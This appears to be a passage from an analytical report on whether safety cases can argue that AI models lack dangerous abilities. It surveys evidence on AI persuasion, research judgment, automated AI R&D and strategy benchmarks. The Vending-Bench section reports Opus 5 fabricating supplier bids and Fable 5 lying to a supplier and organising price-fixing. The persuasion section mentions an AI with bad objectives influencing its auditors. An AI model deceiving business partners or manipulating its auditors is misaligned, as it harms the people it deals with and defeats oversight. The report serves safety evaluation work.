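No published experiment appears to measure how people's change of opinion varies with a model's reasoning effort. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) comes closest. It tests models whose extended thinking researchers can switch on and off, but the audience also consists of models. The reward model experiment seems to be the only large best-of-n test on people, and it compares a single draft with the best of 12 or 20, with no points in between. The returns might be small, but there is very little evidence from persuasion for Premise 1 of the inability argument, that measured returns are small over the tested range.

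*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026), a later paper, did vary how much text the model showed its audience. In the ordinary condition, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. In a constrained condition, the researchers held it to about 55 words per reply and a delay of 92 seconds, roughly the pace of a human debater. The constraints reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If length accounted for the whole difference, the gain would be nearly 6 points per tenfold increase in words.

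The delay changed too, so the calculation is only illustrative. It also can't be extrapolated far, because people read at a limited speed. But it separates hidden reasoning from visible text, which a single token count would combine. Hidden reasoning might add little to persuasion even if visible text adds a lot, so an evaluator would have to measure each separately.

### Against debaters and canvassers

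The main purpose of that study was to compare AI with skilled people. A developer could once have proposed expert human persuasiveness as an upper bound for AI systems, but the experiments show that AI has exceeded this bound in text conversations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three used ten UK policy stances and measured opinions much as before. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, argued by providing information. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person.

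| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

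The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

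The coached debaters did tie with the constrained AI. In the pooled data, the unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained version made about 12. The number of claims predicted the persuasive effect well for both people and AI. AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how fast it can produce relevant claims. That ability does not depend on judging hard-to-check qualities, so a shortage of verifiers could not have held it back.

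The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. For this task the researchers gave the AI a different strategy, which was to use concrete facts about what each donation achieves, because earlier work had found that what changes people's attitudes does not necessarily change their actions.

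Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, so the results may not extend to people who would rather not talk, or to persuaders the audience already knows.

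### One open conversation and eight weeks of covert argument

A field experiment from November 2026 found very different results for AI persuasion in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

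Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

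This bears on premise 2, that the test tasks represent the harmful ability. If the feared harm is a popular assistant quietly shifting its users' politics, a paid conversation on an assigned topic is a poor proxy. For an inability argument, though, the error is on the safe side, because a system that fails to persuade a captive, attentive participant is unlikely to do better with passing remarks to its users. Tests of single messages underestimate the ability, because a model that seems harmless in them may be much more persuasive in conversation.

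A bound based on the covert result would rest on a single study design, in which the chatbot waited for the topic to arise. An attacker would not have to wait. The comparison also varies several things at once, including how open the persuasion was and how much of the conversation concerned the policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if the chatbot reached most of the voters.

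For other harms, the open conversation is the closer match. A scammer or a fundraiser needs to persuade only the people who reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention another case, in which an AI system with bad objectives tries to influence its auditors. Like the survey participants, auditors are paid to read what the system writes.

Other experiments confirm that results depend on the setting:

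- Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the model was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health, and Indian participants' results often differed from those of the other two countries.
- Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, surveyed 19,145 people and found that seven frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.
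- *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had people choose a book with a chatbot's help and found no significant differences between five frontier models. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasive intent, 40.7 percent of participants chose a sponsored book. When participants knew in advance that it would promote certain products, more than half still did.
- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions beforehand reduced persuasion on all 60 of the political issues tested.

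Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that the model's result on health was weak because safety training made it cautious and repetitive. If they are right, the low score is a spurious failure and can't support an inability argument.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion is one of the few fuzzy domains where test results can be compared with real events, and he finds no evidence that persuasive AI has had real-world effects to match its test scores. If he is right, high scores on fuzzy tasks may overstate ability elsewhere too, for instance in AI research. Successful covert influence would leave little public evidence, however, which weakens this inference. The effects may also be limited by access to an audience, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest, because attention is limited and people are difficult to reach at all. A safety case that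 relied on this limit would depend on the world in which the system operates, and would have to be revised if people began discussing politics with chatbots at length.

### Simulated audiences as verifiers

If a model could accurately predict how people respond, a user could test thousands of replies on simulated listeners and send a real person only the best one.

Existing simulators produce very different absolute persuasion rates. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) compares its own simulated audience with those of three other persuasion benchmarks. With the model DeepSeek playing the listeners, the paper's most successful persuasion method persuaded 37 percent of them in the new benchmark and 89 to 100 percent in the others. A capability bound depends on the absolute rate, so it can't rest on numbers that vary this much with the choice of simulator.

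Selecting a reply requires only ranking the candidates, and simulated listeners agree better on rankings. The same method came first on all four benchmarks, whether the listener was DeepSeek or GPT-5 nano. But the simulated listeners ranked only three broad methods, which doesn't establish that a simulator can rank twelve similar replies as a real person would.

Evidence about real people is thin. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares its simulator with only 84 human cases. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, go further and use simulated listeners for training. One model, the sender, tries to move another, the receiver, toward a target position. The sender's reward is

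$$r = v(a,\omega) - \hat{v}(\mu_0)$$

where *v* is the value to the sender of the stance *a* that the receiver ends up taking in state of the world *ω*, and *v̂*(*μ*₀) is the value the sender could have expected from the receiver's prior belief *μ*₀, with no message. A reply therefore earns a positive reward only if it beats silence.

After this training, a sender with three billion parameters reached gains comparable to those of much larger models. It also did better against receivers it had not trained with, so it had not merely learned the quirks of a single receiver. But all the receivers were language models, which could share weaknesses that people lack. In Cheng and You's human check, 45 people annotated 149 transcripts to assess whether the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable, but the check did not measure whether the trained sender could persuade people. Cheng and You also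 cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, in which models' scores for persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements.

The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a kind of simulated audience, passed a harder test when its choices made the open models more persuasive to new participants. So an easy-to-run verifier for persuasion already exists, at least for political conversations with British survey participants. It performs poorly on replies from commercial models, and no one has shown that it works for other kinds of people or topics. A bound that depends on persuasion being hard to check would need an argument that nobody will build a better verifier, and building the first took about 56,000 conversations.

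### Where the danger level would go

Developers' frameworks do not define a dangerous level of persuasion in the units these experiments use. OpenAI used to grade its models on persuasion, and Cheng and You note that it classed GPT-4o as a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, though its Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. This level is aimed at models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

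The word "substantially" is hard to convert into points. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Measuring opinions before and after a conversation doesn't show which of the two caused a change. Google DeepMind's study recorded manipulative tactics separately from their effects and found no clear relationship between how often the model used them and how well they worked.

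Even if a developer set a threshold in points, it would have to specify how long after a conversation to measure the change in opinion. Frontier models move opinion by about 13 points right after a conversation and by about 2 points some months later. The same system would exceed a 5-point threshold right after the conversation but not months later.

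## Research judgment: more thinking helps less than a better model

Research judgment is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running and to tell whether they would support the claims that rest on them. A researcher may wait months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, whereas people in a persuasion experiment can report a change of mind within minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, treats research judgment as separate from execution. According to Anthropic, its model Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people are still better, "for now", at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

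An upper bound on models' research judgment would be valuable to a developer, because models that run experiments well but choose them badly can't do AI research on their own. They therefore can't start a cycle in which each generation builds a better successor without human direction. Developers' safety margins on automated research are also shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

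### Planted flaws in published experiments

Two independent research proposals usually differ in so many ways that it is hard to establish which is sounder. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing an experiment with a copy that has a flaw added. The experiments came from 981 papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation. A language model wrote up central experiments from these papers as proposals of about 1,050 words, planned a flaw for each one and edited it into a copy. The typical edit changed 2 percent of the text, or about 20 words. Automated checks then discarded pairs in which, for example, the edit made no difference to the experiment or the wording revealed the flaw. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs.

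The flaws fall into eight types. The most common, which accounts for a fifth of the pairs, is that something else changes along with the factor under test. For instance, someone comparing a new training method with an old one might also give the new one more data, so either the method or the data could explain a better result. Other types include a measure that doesn't match the claim and test data that leaks into training.

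The model under test sees the research question and both designs, and must pick the sounder one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the original design both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always picking the first design would score zero.

Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 scored about 43 percent. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, declined to answer 7.8 percent of the pairs. It scored 79.6 percent on the rest, or 73.5 percent with refusals counted as errors. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to answer, so a safety case that argues inability could not use the lower figure.

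The headline score for Opus 4.6 makes the model look closer to guessing than it was. On 871 pairs (47 percent), it picked the original in exactly one of the two orders, usually when the original came first. It was wrong in both orders on only about 10 percent. Its average accuracy on single judgments was about 66 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance, and Opus 5 reached between 86 and 88 percent. Opus 5 is therefore ahead by 35 points on the headline measure but by only about 21 on single judgments, because part of its advantage is giving the same answer in both orders.

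Asking again with the order swapped also gives a user a crude way to check the model's answers, using twice the compute. When the two answers from Opus 4.6 agreed, they were right about four times in five. By the same calculation, the figure for Opus 5 is more than nine times in ten. Disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, but it identifies the pairs that need a person's attention.

The absolute scores are harder to use than the differences between models. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders, so every score would be higher on an unfiltered set. Small gaps between companies' models mean little, because most of the team works at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Claude models built and checked the pairs.

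Some of the labels are also doubtful. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from these reviews that 86 percent of the benchmark is valid (95 percent interval 81 to 91). In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. Only 66 percent of the pairs that three strong models had all failed were valid. A judge that was right on every valid pair and picked consistently but at random on the invalid ones would score about 93 percent, so Opus 5 has perhaps 15 points left to gain instead of 22.

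There is no human score to compare with these figures. Before learning which design was flawed, the reviewers preferred the original on 59 percent of the pairs, but Ebadian and colleagues warn against reading this as human performance, because the sample deliberately contained many hard pairs and reviewers could answer "unclear". A developer therefore can't say what a competent researcher would score, and premise 5 of the inability argument would require that score.

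### Longer thinking or a newer model

Ebadian and colleagues also varied how long models thought. On 1,000 of the pairs, they ran each model with adjustable reasoning at all its effort settings and plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens per judgment, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose with compute in every model, but each doubling of tokens added less toward the top of the range, so returns diminished more strongly than AISI found on its cyber tasks.

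Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most of the other models at their best settings. The comparison has to use token counts because setting names mean different things at different companies. At "low" effort, the Gemini and GPT models wrote roughly ten times as many tokens as Opus 4.7.

A safety case for Opus 4.6 based on its curve could have truthfully stated that longer thinking brought smaller and smaller gains and left the model an unreliable judge of experiments. That bound might still hold for Opus 4.6, but it would not have predicted Opus 5's performance.

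Even for a single model, accuracy was still rising with effort, though more slowly. These results also come from judging each pair only once in each order. Nobody seems to have tested how much a user could gain by combining many judgments, or whether the general-purpose verifiers that help select software repairs would also help select experiments.

### Noticing a flaw and weighing it

When a model chose the flawed design, its reasoning often mentioned the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues read the explanations behind wrong answers and found that models excused the flaw because it was common practice, because the proposal disclosed it, or because the flawed version gave more detail. In one pair, the flawed design left failed cases out of a win rate. The model called this a red flag when the original design came first, but praised the exclusion as the right way to isolate the effect under study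 when the order was reversed.

A separate check makes it unlikely that the one-sided successes were lucky guesses. Where a model had picked the original in only one order, another model compared its explanation for that answer with a hidden description of the flaw. In 92 percent of these cases, Opus 4.6's explanation identified the flaw and why it mattered. The evidence that it also saw the flaw when it answered wrongly is weaker, and comes from reading examples.

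The difference matters for a bound. A model that lacks a concept needs more knowledge, whereas one that has the concept and gives it too little weight may only need a better prompt. To find out which was the case, Ebadian and colleagues tried several prompts with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had failed:

- Telling the model that one design contained a planted flaw improved both models' accuracy.
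- Naming the type of flaw as well produced the largest further gain.
- Adding separate reviews of each design, with criticisms sorted by severity, helped without revealing that anyone had tampered with a design. Opus 4.7 gained more from this than Gemini did.
- Combining all three worked best for Opus 4.7, while Gemini gained nothing beyond what the flaw type had given it.

The pairs were chosen because models had failed them, so we should expect some improvement on any second try. The differences between the new prompts are therefore more informative than their gain over the original prompt.

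Real proposals don't come with labels naming their flaws, but a user could have a model write the separate reviews, or ask about each of the eight types in turn. Such a checklist would take about eight times as much compute and would produce false alarms, and nobody has shown how much of the gain would remain. Still, an evaluator who used only the plain question would underestimate what a careful user could get from the same model, so premise 3 would fail.

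Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each design alone from 0 to 100, averaged three ratings, and checked whether the original scored higher than its flawed copy. Every model did worse than in direct comparison, by 4 to 19 points. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Writing a separate rubric for each item did not close the gap. How often a model solved a pair in one format correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with how often it solved that pair in the other.

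Ebadian and colleagues conclude that the head-to-head scores overstate how well models would evaluate proposals in practice, where no near-identical alternative draws attention to the flaw. Overstating ability makes an inability argument more conservative, but a developer who wanted to claim that a model reviews experiments well would have to use the lower scores.

### Training a model on citations

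Better prompts might help a model use the judgment it already has. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can improve that judgment. They judged an idea by how many citations it later received. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and predicted which paper had more citations. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

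As in *Tampered ML*, an answer counted in the tests only if it was right in both orders. The results for a model with 30 billion parameters were:

| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers published through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
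| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

On the first test, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent, about the same as the trained model. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, and larger models did better after training. Training raised the accuracy of a model with only four billion parameters from 58.1 to 77.3 percent.

Part of the improvement may be greater consistency, as with Opus 5. The smallest model scored 5.3 percent before training, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and 61.9 percent afterwards. It must have been giving contradictory or unusable answers at first, and it could learn to avoid those without learning taste. The larger models started well above chance, so this explains less of their gains.

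The trained models also learned more than which authors and topics are popular. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member or had closely matched topics. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science, it improved by 6.5 points on physics, compared with 16.8 when the training included physics. About a third of the gain carried over to mathematics, and about half to the remaining fields. This suggests that much of what the model learned is specific to a field, though some of it is general.

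Tong and colleagues then used the four-billion-parameter judge to train models that propose ideas. Each model read a recent paper and suggested several follow-up projects, and the judge rewarded them by pairwise comparison, as in the fiction training by Motwani and colleagues. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to those of the original model 81.5 percent of the time. With a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against some judge of ideas, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on papers published after the training period.

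These results are weaker evidence than the citation tests. Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, so the only evidence that the ideas are good is that language models rated them favorably. The trained model also won 54.2 percent of its comparisons with GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3 percent before training, but those same three models made up the judging panel.

Predicting citations is also a different task from choosing experiments, and an easier one. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, which a person deciding whether to run the experiment doesn't know. Citations measure attention as well as merit, and Tong and colleagues note that some important papers get few at first. The study doesn't test whether the trained judge would notice a confounded comparison.

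For a capability bound, the most worrying feature of the method is that the data were easy to get. Training a judge of persuasion took tens of thousands of paid conversations, but the citation record already exists and grows every day. Developers could also get a similar signal for soundness, since a procedure that plants flaws in good experiments can produce labelled training pairs as easily as test questions. Ebadian and colleagues ask that nobody train on their benchmark, and warn that models trained on it might learn superficial signs of tampering instead of the reasoning. They have kept their construction pipeline private, but a large developer could build its own version.

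### Research tasks that come with a score

Some research problems are scored numerically, so a model can try something, see the result and try again. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one such task. Papers that introduce a new deep learning method often compare it with weak alternatives, which makes the method look better than it is. The researchers took 36 prediction problems from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals and had Opus 5 build a competing model for each, without pretrained components or specialised chips.

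The measure was how much of the published method's advantage over a trivial rule the competitor recovered. If a trivial rule such as always guessing the average scores 0.50 and the published network scores 0.90, a competitor that scores 0.88 has recovered 95 percent. The median across the 36 problems was 95.5 percent, and the competitor matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. Of 180 attempts, 23 produced nothing that the program could score.

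On nine problems, Ellington and colleagues compared ways of spending more compute:

| Set-up | Mean share of advantage recovered |
|---|---|
| One attempt, program may run for 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One attempt, program may run for 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five attempts, chosen by the agent's own validation score | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Rounds of revision for up to five hours | 0.96 |

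More running time for a single attempt added nothing, while set-ups that could compare results and build on them did better, as one would expect if a score makes extra compute useful. But none of the gains is statistically significant (the smallest adjusted p is 0.16), and the set-ups differed in more than compute. In the revision runs and the 150-minute attempts, the agent could read documentation that often stated the published score, and in two of the five-hour runs it used those scores to estimate its own results. The study is therefore weak evidence that extra compute helps more on scored research tasks than on judging proposals, especially since accuracy on *Tampered ML* also rose with effort.

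Anthropic's results on scored tasks are larger, although they mostly compare different models. At each release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up a small training program, with correctness checks fixed in advance. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the gap between a known floor and ceiling in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

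Scores can also replace some judgment. When models read proposals in *Tampered ML*, one of the flaws they miss is an unfair comparison. An agent that can build a strong competitor in half an hour can run a fair comparison instead of having to spot an unfair one by reading. A bound measured on models that only read proposals would not cover an agent that can also run experiments. Running experiments helps only where they are quick, and it doesn't help with deciding which question is worth asking.

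### How much of its own research Anthropic hands over

Benchmarks don't measure how much judgment companies already delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic arrived at the figure by examining internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and grading the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90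 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The index is weak evidence about research judgment, because at AL4 a person still supplies the high-level prompt. The AI decides what needs doing only at AL5. The share of work at AL4 could in principle rise from 26 to 100 percent while people still chose every research direction. A developer also can't cite the absence of AL5 work as proof that Claude can't do it, since the company may not have let Claude work that way.

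*When AI builds itself* describes a test that comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. Here too, the improvement is between models, and Anthropic does not report how the win rate changes with longer thinking.

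Suppose, though, that a bound on research judgment did hold. It would limit how far AI could speed up research, but the limit might be high. If people must do a share *d* of the work and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{d + (1-d)/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Anthropic suggests that direction-setting might be a single-digit percentage of the work. If *d* is 5 percent and the rest goes ten times faster, research would go about 7 times faster. The limit would be 20 times, however fast the rest became. The formula leaves out waiting for scarce computing power and assumes that people have no more to review when output grows. Anthropic already finds that human code review has become a bottleneck, so the real gain would be smaller.

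There are signs that such a speed-up has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed much of this was due to help from AI. METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If both findings are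 right, AI was already accelerating its own development while people still supplied the most important ideas.

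## Strategy: what games and simulated businesses can show

Strategy means choosing a long-term course of action, against other agents or under uncertainty, in a situation that nobody can repeat. A researcher who doubts an experiment can run it again, but a model that drafts ten business plans can't try them all and keep the best.

A simulator removes this difficulty, but only within the setting it simulates. The planner can restart the same situation, try another plan and compare the results. Games come with a built-in simulator, which is why the first strong evidence that planning helps in a domain involving a lot of conversation came from a board game.

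### How Cicero planned

Researchers at Meta described Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in the journal *Science* in 2022. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. No rule determines whether a message was a good one, but the rules do determine exactly what happens on the board. Cicero used them as follows:

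1. A model trained on human games predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. For a given combination of moves, the rules gave the next position.
3. A value network, trained on games that the system had played against copies of itself, estimated how well each player would eventually do from that position.
4. A planning algorithm shifted probability toward moves with higher estimated values.
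5. A language model wrote messages consistent with the planned moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or likely to harm Cicero's position.

In step 4, the probability of a move *a* was proportional to

$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where *τ*(*a*) is how likely a human would be to play the move, *Q*(*a*) is its estimated value and *λ* sets how closely the plan must follow human habits. Suppose people choose one move 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the estimated values are 0.3 and 0.4. With *λ* = 0.1, the better move's probability rises from 20 to about 40 percent. With *λ* = 0.03 it rises to about 88 percent.

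The human term was included because the rules are enough to simulate the board perfectly but not to predict how people will play. Agents that learn only by playing themselves can settle on conventions that no human shares, and then misjudge what their human allies will do.

In 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games and found that it consistently outplayed people but struggled with deception and persuasion. Its advantage apparently came from the part of the game it could simulate. For a capability bound, this means that planning can improve performance even in a partly fuzzy domain, as long as enough of the domain has rules.

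Richer games have been harder. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark based on the game Civilization in which both language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning struggle with the full game. War games don't always measure skill. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models play rival nations and scored how far the models escalated conflicts, which doesn't show whether a model is a good or bad strategist.

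### More reasoning, less money

Most recent tests give a general language model some tools and a simulated business, without a purpose-built planner like Cicero's. The best known is Vending-Bench 2, by Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the published figure is an average of five runs.

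*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports one of the few strategy tests with results at different levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at the "High" setting than at "Max", where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's context window, so the program had to condense earlier material more than twice as often and the model lost track of what had happened.

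If that explanation is right, the fall in performance comes from the scaffold, which McFadyen and colleagues had warned can cause false plateaus. Vending-Bench has its own system for managing context, so Claude's context editing was switched off (Anthropic, 2026). A user who combined maximum effort with better memory might get a different curve.

Results for the next model, Claude Fable 5, were more clearly flat across effort levels. Anthropic ran it at every level and got its best result, $5,680, at high effort. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes all the model's runs, whatever the effort, as falling in roughly the same band, well below Opus 4.7. A developer could fairly say that the measured return to reasoning effort for Fable 5 on this task was small.

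Fable 5's earnings were also low. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and Fable 5 earned about 9 percent of that, although nobody has shown that a person can reach the estimate. But the bound would not have held for long. By August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Opus 5, about twice Fable 5's best result, though possibly on a more competitive version of the test.

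Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids along the way, so some low scores might reflect scruples instead of inability. Andon Labs found deception by several of Opus 4.8's predecessors but none by Opus 4.8. However, most of the failures it lists for Opus 4.8 are due to incompetence. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Fable 5 lied to a supplier and organised price-fixing but still scored poorly. Scruples therefore explain little of these results, but an evaluator would have to check this for every new model, because a user can often remove a model's scruples through training.

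### Ranking thirty ventures

Other evidence on effort comes from a test with real outcomes. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) studied 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Nineteen language models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers published the predictions before the outcomes were known.

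For comparison, 346 managers recruited online each judged three pairs of projects, and the team combined their answers into one ranking. Three current or recent MBA students, with backgrounds in fields such as venture capital and consulting, each ranked all 30 projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
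| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The average model scored about 0.51, higher than the best investor. Gemini's lead over that investor was only borderline significant (p = 0.063) because the sample had just 30 projects. In a second sample of 26 projects, correlations were somewhat lower, but many of the same models did well.

GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71 at low, default and high reasoning effort. The test could easily have missed a worthwhile effect of effort, because even a difference of 0.29 was only borderline significant. Comparisons of models with and without reasoning gave mixed results. Reasoning helped one Grok model a great deal, but DeepSeek's reasoning model ranked the projects less accurately than its ordinary chat model.

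Combining forecasters didn't help either. The three best models together scored about 0.69, below Gemini alone. However, Csaszar and colleagues identified Gemini as the best model after seeing the outcomes. Someone investing in October 2025 couldn't have known which model to trust, so a fairer comparison would use a model chosen in advance.

They also measured how much of the money raised by the top five projects went to each forecaster's five picks. The managers' picks received 85 percent and the best-ranking investor's 50 percent, which reverses their order in the table. Two projects account for 78 percent of that money, so a forecaster's score depends mainly on whether the five picks included both.

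The tournament is realistic, but it tests only one part of strategy. The models judged other people's plans once, from standard summaries, and no rival reacted to their choices. Csaszar and colleagues make the same point and propose tests with strategic interaction as the next step. Good results in the tournament therefore don't show that a model can carry out a strategy for a year.

### A betting season and a missing curve

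*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests strategy over a longer period. A model bets throughout the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League, given past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds. On each matchday it can revise its forecasting program, place bets and see the results. Its aim is to make its bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run.

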